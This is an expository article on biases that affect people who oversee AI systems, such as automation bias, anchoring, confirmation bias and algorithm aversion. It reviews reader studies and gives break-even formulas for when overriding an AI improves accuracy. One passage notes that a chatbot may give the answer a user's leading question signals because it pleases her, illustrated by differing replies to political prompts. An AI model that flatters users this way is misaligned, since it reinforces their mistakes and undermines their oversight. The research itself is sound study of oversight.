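# Psychological biases in how people use and oversee AI, and whether overseers should be trained against them

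## Overseers, reliance and what counts as a bias

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks, approves, corrects or stops what an AI system produces or does. Hospitals, public agencies and software firms rely on overseers to catch a system's mistakes, and the law sometimes requires them to appoint one. Researchers find that overseers make systematic errors: they follow suggestions they had reason to reject, reject suggestions they had reason to follow, and overlook problems the system did not flag.

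A radiologist who reads a mammogram beside an AI suggestion must decide how suspicious the image looks, and she can examine the image herself. An official with a risk score for a benefit claim must decide whether to open an investigation. He can compare the score with a file, but he may never learn whether the score was right. A developer who supervises a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, must allow or refuse an action before it takes effect. All three overseers decide whether to accept the AI's output, but they differ in how much independent evidence they have, how soon they learn whether the output was right, and how much harm a mistake does.

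### Bias and the standard behind it

A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgement, so it does not cancel out over many cases as random errors tend to. A radiologist who misreads one image has made an error, but she has a bias if her readings drift towards the machine's suggestions across hundreds of images by more than the machine's record warrants.

Agreement with the truth is too harsh a standard for judging whether an overseer is biased. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases, an overseer working alone is right in 80%, and nothing in a case shows her which of the two is right when they disagree. If she always follows the system, she will be right in 95% of cases, and any other policy will do worse. She will also accept all of the system's errors, and someone who looks only at those errors will conclude that she trusts machines too much, even though she made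 the best use of what she knew.

A fairer comparison is with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares how much a real person relies on the AI with how much a rational decision-maker would. The person over-relies if she relies on it more than the rational decision-maker would, and under-relies if she relies on it less. The framework's second benchmark is a rational decision-maker who must rely on the AI as much as the real person does, but who correctly judges, case by case, how likely the AI and the human each are to be right. Since both rely on the AI the same amount, a person who scores below this benchmark must be relying on it in the wrong cases.

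Rational deference is a problem for oversight. An overseer who always follows the system may be maximising accuracy, but she no longer acts as a check, and the organisation could get the same decisions without her. She is useful only if she can sometimes recognise a wrong output, and finding out whether she can requires measurement.

### Automation bias

The best-known bias in this field is automation bias, which means giving an automated suggestion more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify. It produces errors of commission and omission. In a commission error, the overseer acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a radiologist rates a harmless finding as more suspicious because the system did. In an omission error, the overseer misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the system did not mark.

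The standard reference on commission errors is still an older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it. For 12 of the next 40, the researchers deliberately suggested a wrong category.

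| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced gave the correct category in fewer than half of those cases. That group had only five people, against eleven in each of the other two, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were also more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that made the finding look worse than it was.

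These figures do not measure how much AI harms radiologists, although people often cite them that way. The researchers never had the same readers work without suggestions, a limitation that the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. The fall from about 80% to about 20% therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and nobody can separate the two using this design. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the suggestions did not come from a real AI, that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He treats the experiment as proof that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in routine screening.

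A later and smaller reader study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include the missing comparison. Its nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without the AI. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. So wrong suggestions do make readings worse, at least among novices, though the most experienced readers did no worse on this task.

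Omission errors have had less attention. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the size of the drop may be different in a clinic.

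An AI system can mislead its overseers whenever it errs and still improve screening overall, as long as it rarely errs and often helps. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, researchers randomised more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading work by 44%.

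Automation bias also covers only part of what can go wrong. People can make the opposite mistake and reject advice because it came from a machine. They can also be drawn towards the first value they see (anchoring), look for evidence that fits their own view, be swayed by fluent or flattering wording, or overestimate their ability to spot errors. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) concerns another bias, base-rate neglect, in which people judge a case without regard to how common the condition is. The name "automation bias" may also overstate the machine's role. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some failures of oversight involve no bias, as when a reviewer is tired or has no authority to stop the system.

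### Four outcomes

To see whether an overseer relies on the AI too much or too little, one has to sort her decisions by whether the AI was right and whether she followed it.

| | Overseer follows the AI | Overseer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance (a wrongful override) |
| **AI wrong** | Overreliance (a missed error) | Corrective override |

Overreliance here means accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both words describe outcomes, so the rational overseer in the earlier example, who followed a 95% reliable system every time, overrelies in 5% of her cases but has no automation bias. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is separate from a general tendency to accept or reject them. If an overseer has good discrimination, her cases fall mainly in the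 top-left and bottom-right cells. If she has none, she follows right and wrong outputs at the same rate, whether that rate is high or low.

Researchers do not all use the words this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found the measures fragmented. They favour a definition of appropriate reliance that is, in effect, telling good advice from bad and acting on that judgement. They also separate reliance, which is observable in decisions, from trust, which is an attitude. A clerk may distrust a system and still have to use it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to whether errors get through. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so results about "people" and AI advice may not hold for professionals.

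The table also doesn't show whether the AI influenced the overseer, because she may have accepted an answer she would have given anyway. Some experimenters therefore record the person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes two measures that this allows: how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, and how often they switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. A perfect score is 100% on both. Both measures exclude cases where the first answer matched the advice, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI.

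### When overriding helps

Whether an overseer improves on the AI depends on the share of cases in which the AI is right (*p*), the share of its wrong outputs that she overrides (*w*) and the share of its right outputs that she overrides (*r*). In a yes/no task, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer.

The final decision is right in two situations: the AI was right and she left it alone, or the AI was wrong and she overrode it. Final accuracy is therefore

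p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w.

The AI alone would have scored *p*. Subtract that, and the overseer's net contribution is (1 − p)w − pr, the errors she fixes minus the errors she adds. It is positive only if

w / r > p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct. If the AI is right in 75% of cases, the overseer must override wrong outputs at more than 3 times the rate at which she overrides right ones. This threshold rises to 9 times at 90% accuracy and 99 times at 99%.

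If an AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer overrides 50% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, she fixes 50 errors but overturns 180 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 90% to 77%, even though she can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, being two and a half times as likely to override a wrong one. Accuracy would still fall if she caught all 100 errors, because she would still overturn 180 correct answers. To break even while catching half the errors, she could override no more than about 5.6% of the right answers.

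Her total of 230 overrides was already a warning, because the AI gave only 100 wrong answers and so at least 130 of the overrides had to be mistakes. A reviewer on a yes/no task who overrides more than twice as often as the AI errs will always lower accuracy. Below that level, the count alone is little guide to whether accuracy rises or falls. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of joint accuracy possible for a given amount of reliance. If an AI is right in two thirds of cases and people override it in one third, joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3%, when every override changes a right answer, to 100%, when every override corrects a wrong one.

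The rule has an uncomfortable implication for systems that improve. A reviewer who overrides 50% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones is a clear asset beside an AI that is right 90% of the time: per 1,000 cases she fixes 50 errors and adds 18. Put the same reviewer beside an AI that is right 99% of the time and she fixes 5 errors and adds about 20. Her skill has not changed. (In practice it might, because the errors of a better system may be harder to see, or occasionally so odd that they are easier.)

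So far every mistake has counted the same, which is seldom true. Let a missed AI error cost *k* times as much as a wrongful override. Each fix is then worth *k* and each added error costs 1, and the condition becomes

w / r > p / (k(1 − p)).

The reviewer who fixes 50 errors and adds 180 is worth having if *k* exceeds 3.6. For the developer with the coding agent, *k* may be far larger. Refusing a harmless command wastes a few minutes, while approving a destructive one may destroy a database, so the developer can tolerate many needless refusals.

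How bad an error is usually depends on what the AI's output was, so it is safer to apply the rule to each kind of output separately. Suppose that a screening system is right 99.5% of the time when it calls a scan clear, and that a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall. The reviewer then needs a ratio of about 2 on the "clear" scans, compared with 199 if both errors were equally bad. If *k* is so large that the required ratio falls below 1, reversing every output of that kind would be better than accepting them all, and the organisation should change the system's default before it addresses the reviewer's performance. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which must be subtracted from any benefit of her review.

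### Following more and discriminating better

Because most AI advice is right in most of these settings, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise accuracy, whether or not they have become better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that quantifies the difference. In it, 240 people with some experience of used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or overpriced. Three automotive experts had determined the right answers. A language model gave advice on every listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right for exactly 75% of them.

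Four groups of 60 saw the advice in different forms. One saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw the model's two component verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the technical specifications alone. The other two groups saw the same two displays with written explanations added. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to the results.

| Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final accuracy | Override ratio w / r (3 needed) |
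|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 1.4 |
| Verdict and components | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 1.3 |
| Verdict and explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 1.4 |
| Verdict, components and explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 1.6 |

People who saw the richest display were about five percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the bare verdict, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors. They followed both right and wrong advice more often, by similar amounts. The gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice was about 12 percentage points with the bare verdict and about 13 with the richest display, so people became hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. A designer who measured only accuracy would miss this. All four groups also finished well below the 75% accuracy they would have reached by accepting every suggestion, as the override ratios imply.

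Showing the components made people follow right advice more often and correct wrong advice measurably less often, and its net effect on accuracy was not statistically significant. Explanations raised accuracy by about three points, with no detectable change in how often people corrected wrong advice. The experiment could have missed a modest change there, because only a quarter of the judgements, four per person, involved wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues interpret both results as more adherence without better detection, and they point out that the benefit depends on whether the AI or the user is the better judge. If the AI had been less reliable than its users, the same push towards following it would have lowered accuracy.

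Showing the component verdicts affected participants' decisions when the verdicts agreed with each other, but had almost no effect when they disagreed. When the verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but corrected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). They seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether the components agreed or not. In a deployed system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people who learned the outcomes of their decisions might come to use it as a warning, but these participants received no such feedback.

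## Anchoring and confirmation bias

An overseer may accept a wrong suggestion from an AI for reasons other than deference to a machine. She may have stayed too close to the first number she saw, and would have done the same if a colleague had offered it. Or she may already have held the same wrong view, so the suggestion seemed to confirm it.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later judgement too close to a first value or answer. It can occur even when the first value contains no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which experienced legal professionals threw two dice, and their sentencing decisions shifted towards the number they had thrown.

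Confirmation bias means seeking, noticing or weighting evidence that fits what one already believes. It depends on how the evidence relates to the belief, so the same AI suggestion can trigger it in one overseer but not another. Automation bias, by contrast, depends on the source being a machine. Researchers do not always separate anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats anchoring on an AI's output as an aspect of automation bias. The difference matters in practice because a warning about machines will do little for an overseer who would anchor on a number from any source.

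### A test that separates them

Suppose 20% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells, and researchers show pathologists a suggestion of 50%. Half of the pathologists see the suggestion before they judge the image, and half see it only after writing down their own estimate. Within each half, the researchers tell some pathologists that the suggestion came from an AI system and the rest that it came from a colleague. They give everyone the same information about how often the adviser has been right. Otherwise, pathologists might reasonably expect the AI system to be more accurate, and giving it more weight would not be a bias.

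| Comparison | Anchoring predicts | Automation bias predicts | Confirmation bias predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label or colleague label | Equal pull | More pull with the AI label | Equal pull |
| Suggestion before or after the reader's own estimate | More pull when it comes before | Extra pull from the AI label in either order | An effect mainly when it comes after, once the reader has a view |
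| Reader's own estimate near 50% or near 20% | Reader stays near her own number in both cases | Trust in the suggestion does not depend on her estimate | Readier acceptance and less checking when her estimate was near 50% |

Asking overseers to record their own answer before they see the AI's is a common remedy for one bias, but it exposes them to another. De Brito Duarte and Campos point out in *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that someone who judges first can become anchored on their own estimate. If the AI then agrees, they may accept its answer without further thought, and if it disagrees, they may stick to their own.

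There is some evidence for separate parts of this test. In an experiment reported in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchor either before or after the background information for an estimate. Their estimates were 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was when the anchor came first, and 68% as far when it came after the information. The direction fits anchoring, but the size of the effect is doubtful because the paper reports an effect size of 0.52, while its own means and spreads imply nearly 0.8. On labels, *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites earlier work in which advice raised people's certainty more when it agreed with their first judgement than when it did not. Once people heeded the advice, they used it to a similar extent whether the label named an AI or their peers. Confirmation bias would predict both results without any special deference to machines.

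### How each bias works

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described anchoring in 1974, explained it as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the anchor and moves away from it only until she reaches a value that seems plausible. If a pathologist would find anything from 15% to 30% plausible for an image, she will come down from an anchor of 50% and stop near 30%, or go up from an anchor of 5% and stop near 15%. Her two estimates for the same image would differ by about 15 points.

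Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, so people in a hurry can be expected to stop sooner. *What's the Difference?* cites a study in which people given 25 seconds per decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people given 10. But Rosbach and colleagues mention research on consumers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

Anchors may also work by changing what a person looks for. To decide whether 50% could be right, the pathologist looks for dense clusters of tumour cells, finds a few, and raises her estimate because of them. This is close to confirmation bias, except that she did not come up with the idea she is testing and need not have believed it.

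Confirmation bias proper starts with a belief the person already holds. If the pathologist already thinks that the sample contains few tumour cells, she may spend most of her time on regions where they are sparse, take ambiguous cells for inflammation, and demand more proof of a high estimate than of a low one. An AI's explanation doesn't necessarily help, because users may attend only to the parts that support their view, as de Brito Duarte and Campos note.

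*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that fit this account: people often discount advice that is far from their first judgement, and they trust advice more readily when it matches their beliefs. But in one of the studies it cites, clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed at first. Discounting distant advice can also be sensible. If a competent pathologist estimates about 20% and a system reports 90%, the system may be faulty. She is biased only if she discounts its figure more than their track records justify.

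### Weight of advice

To measure how far advice moves someone, researchers commonly calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 20%, and 1 if she had adopted the AI's figure. If she had moved away from the advice, to 10%, it would be −0.5.

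A weight above zero is not in itself a bias, because good advice ought to move people. How far depends on who is more accurate. Suppose that her errors and the AI's are independent and average out to zero, with variances *R* and *A*. If she gives the advice a weight of *w*, her final error has a variance of

(1 − w)²R + w²A,

which is smallest when

w = R / (R + A).

If a pathologist and an AI are equally accurate, the best weight for her to give the AI's estimate is 0.5. If her errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and the AI's have one of 10, the best weight is 225/325, or about 0.69, so she relies on the AI too little if she moves only halfway toward its estimate.

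Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way from their initial judgement towards the advice they receive. They also cite a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved 54% of the way on average. We can't tell from either figure whether people relied too much on the advice unless we also know how accurate the adviser was compared with them.

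The measure also requires an initial estimate, so a low weight may mean that the person was anchored on her own first number. It can reach extreme values when the advice is close to the initial estimate. For example, someone who starts at 20%, hears 21% and ends at 23% has a weight of 3. Some researchers therefore divide the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and her final distance from the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. This version ignores the direction of the change. The pathologist who reacted against the advice and went from 20% down to 10% would score 0.25, as if she had moved modestly towards it.

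### Pathologists and the AI's estimate

Rosbach and colleagues applied these measures to 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Pathologists do this routinely because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample has too few tumour cells. Their estimates are known to vary widely. The participants first worked alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images with a real AI system that was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

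| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on AI estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average. The researchers used regression to predict each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Across all the images, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. The experts relied somewhat more on the AI when they were short of time. In a separate test using the 0-to-1 measure, average reliance also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54.

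Part of that 0.44 would probably have appeared even if nobody had looked at the AI's figure. A pathologist who makes a second estimate from the same image after two weeks will not repeat her earlier number exactly. Her new estimate and the AI's both depend on what is in the image, so the regression overstates the AI's influence. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown by how much.

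The same problem affects the most worrying result, that the experts moved towards bad advice as well as good. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. When the AI was closer, the expert's first estimate had often been unusually poor, and would tend to improve on a second look even without advice. The gap between the two weights therefore exaggerates how well the experts told good advice from bad.

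To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues turned each estimate into a yes/no answer on whether the sample had the 25% of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI's right answer. These switches therefore slightly increased the number of wrong yes/no answers, although the AI reduced the average error in percentage points. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer is higher than 7%, because the 7% is a share of all assessments with AI, not just those in which the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

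Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition. Their average error was larger under the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but errors varied so much within each set of 19 that the difference may be due to chance.

The experiment shows that experts shift their answers towards a number on the screen, but it doesn't show why. Every suggestion came from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether a colleague's number would have shifted their answers as much.

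### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well looking things up protects people against an AI's wrong answers. The study was part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, read an answer and argument from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave new probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final probabilities. Participants knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time"; it was right on 75% of the questions.

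Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Half of all participants also received research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with the questions and 74% without. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%.

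Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. Participants began with the belief that the AI was probably right, and any page that supported one of its claims may have made them surer of its conclusion, even if the error was elsewhere in the argument. A misleading page could fool an unbiased researcher too, but over many questions her confidence in wrong answers should fall on average, because she should find less support for a false answer than for a true one. The rise means that the participants' research went wrong in some systematic way.

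Confirmation bias is only one possible explanation. The participants were not experts and may have misread specialised sources. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been those for which the easiest pages to find were misleading, in which case people who had never seen its answer would have tended to make the same mistake. To separate these explanations, a study would need to randomly assign some people to research the questions without seeing the AI's answer, then compare their confidence in that answer with everyone else's. The group of ten comes close to this, but it was small and was not part of the randomised experiment.

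An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that considering both sides can weaken the effect. 192 people each answered four questions before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5, which got three of the four right. The conversation raised their accuracy from about 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's answers. Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's answer, roughly tripling the odds they gave it on average, while the others increased them fivefold. Those who read both sides were also right more often when the model was wrong, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

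These biases may also affect evaluators who have not seen the AI's answer. For example, someone deciding whether a powerful model can be trusted may have watched it perform well for months and can guess what it would say about itself. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test oversight methods on judges who already lean towards the model's answer.

### When disagreeing takes more work

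People sometimes accept wrong suggestions simply because rejecting them takes more effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. In this kind of work, called pre-annotation, a system proposes labels for data and people correct them. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value described as right "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the values themselves. Some workers only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while others also had to enter the right one.

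Workers who had to enter the right value rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and time on the task. The extra work made people more willing to accept suggestions but did not clearly change how well they told right values from wrong ones.

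The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as an example of automation bias, but every suggestion carried the AI label, so it is uncertain how much the label contributed. A colleague's suggestions might have produced the same pattern. Beck and colleagues connect the finding to survey research, where respondents learn to avoid answers that lead to further questions. Better evidence of automation bias comes from the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable views of AI missed more errors, which we would not expect if the suggestions had acted only as anchors. This is a correlation, because the experiment did not vary people's attitudes.

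The experiment also tested whether people become anchored on their first impression of a system. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. De Brito Duarte and Campos cite other research in which early success inflated trust. The two results may be compatible, because early errors can reduce trust only among people who notice them, and many of these errors were hard to notice. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

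*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 people that compared AI systems that recommend an answer with systems built around the user's hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations required less evidence and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices. Among the pathologists, by contrast, more experienced ones relied on the AI somewhat less, so expertise may protect people in some tasks but not others.

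### Agreement that looks like confirmation

All these studies concern wrong suggestions that might change someone's mind. A wrong suggestion can also do harm by confirming a mistake an overseer has already made. The AI's agreement looks like a second opinion in favour of her answer, so she becomes more confident and has less reason to check it again.

The value of agreement between two sources depends on whether they make their mistakes independently. Suppose an overseer and an AI are each right in 80% of yes/no cases. If their errors are independent, the AI will also be wrong in a fifth of the cases the overseer gets wrong.

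| Share of the overseer's errors that the AI repeats | Agreements per 1,000 cases | Agreements that are wrong | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the overseer's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI's agreement cuts her chance of being wrong from 20% to about 6%, and she is right to feel more confident. If the AI repeats all of her errors, its agreement is no evidence that she is right. She cannot tell from a single case how many of her errors the AI repeats. If she assumes independence when it repeats half of them, she will expect fewer than half of the mistakes that actually occur when they agree.

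There are good reasons to expect a person and an AI to make some of the same errors. A blurred image may mislead both, and the AI may have learned from labels supplied by people with the same training and blind spots as the person. With a chatbot, the user's question may reveal the answer she expects, and the system may give that answer because it pleases her. Von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, illustrates how leading questions might feed confirmation bias. He asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, ending with "am I right?", and then asked the same about the left. The reply about the right listed specific accusations before it gave the other side, while the reply about the left mostly asked for his views. One pair of prompts proves little about the system, but a user who already agreed with the accusations could easily stop reading before reaching the other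 side.

Professionals are also influenced by whether an AI agrees with them. A 2024 study by Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan, cited by von Felten, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. In pathology, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) set out to measure confirmation bias directly in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. Participants estimated tumour-cell percentages alone and then with AI, making half of the estimates under time pressure. The unaided estimates let the researchers see when the AI's error matched one the participant had already made. Recchia and colleagues cite the study as a case in which working with AI led to confirmation bias.

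The usual measures of reliance miss the harm done when an AI agrees with an overseer's mistake. The weight of advice is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero. The two measures of keeping and switching answers in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* also leave out such cases. The overseer's accuracy doesn't change either, since she was wrong before she saw the AI's answer and is still wrong afterwards. To detect the harm, researchers have to record how confident she was before and after seeing the answer, and whether she went on checking. An organisation that sends a case to a second reviewer only when the overseer and the AI disagree will miss the errors they share.

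## Judging advice by whether it came from a machine

Anchoring and confirmation bias would mislead an overseer just as much if the suggestion came from a colleague. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers give people the same advice and change only whether it is attributed to a person or an algorithm. Some people show algorithm aversion, rejecting advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. Others show algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it.

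Giving advice more weight because it is labelled as human or machine is a bias only if the extra weight is more than the two advisers' records justify, or if people already have evidence that settles the question.

### Losing confidence in a model that errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In three of the experiments, participants played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast real past applicants' percentile ranks among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

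In the first experiment, one group watched the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own with the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's forecasts for ten more applicants.

The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the applicants, and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model beat the human. Even they bet on it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments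 that allowed the comparison.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. Its forecasts in the first experiment were off by 23 percentiles on average, and participants may have expected better. But their own forecasts were off by 27, and seeing this barely changed their confidence in them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. Average confidence in their own forecasts was between 2.5 and 2.7 in all four groups. Pride in their own work can't fully explain the loss of confidence in the model, because people also became less willing to use it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

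Later writers often cited these experiments as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that participants who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human.

### Giving an algorithm more weight

In experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore measured how much weight people gave to advice. The advice was an average of earlier participants' estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to a simple algorithm.

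| Task | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how one person would rate another as a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph task with new participants | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the photograph task, the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164, so people did better the more closely they followed it. Both groups gave the advice too little weight, but those told it came from an algorithm did so less. When another group could choose their adviser, 39 of 52 people picked the algorithm over a fellow participant.

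Few researchers expected this. Logg and colleagues asked 119 of them, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the results of the dating task. On average they predicted that labelling advice as an algorithm's would lower the weight people gave it by 0.14, but the label raised that weight by about 0.11.

### What decides the direction

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the model after seeing its errors, whereas Logg's received advice without learning how accurate it had been. An overseer may therefore start out trusting a new system too much and, after a few visible mistakes, trust it too little. This doesn't always happen. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

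Logg's participants showed a weaker preference for the algorithm's estimate when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. People tend to overrate their own judgement compared with anyone's advice, so when they reject a machine's advice, the reason may have little to do with its coming from a machine. The comparison with one's own estimate is more relevant to overseers, because they usually have a judgement of their own to defend.

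Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people were more averse to algorithms in tasks they regarded as subjective. Logg's dating task asked participants to predict someone else's opinion rather than express their own taste, which may explain why its result seems to contradict this. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to those of a recommender system.

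Expertise tends to reduce reliance on algorithms. In Logg's last experiment, professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) cites more recent research in which experts discounted even sound AI advice. Experts have better grounds than novices for trusting their own judgement, so they should give advice less weight, but Logg's professionals gave it too little.

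People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), using three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts. Most overseers can change or reject an output, so they may be less averse to algorithms than people who faced the all-or-nothing choice in the 2015 experiments. But a 2024 study by Tse and colleagues found that more freedom over the final decision could lead people to rely too much on an algorithm that performed poorly.

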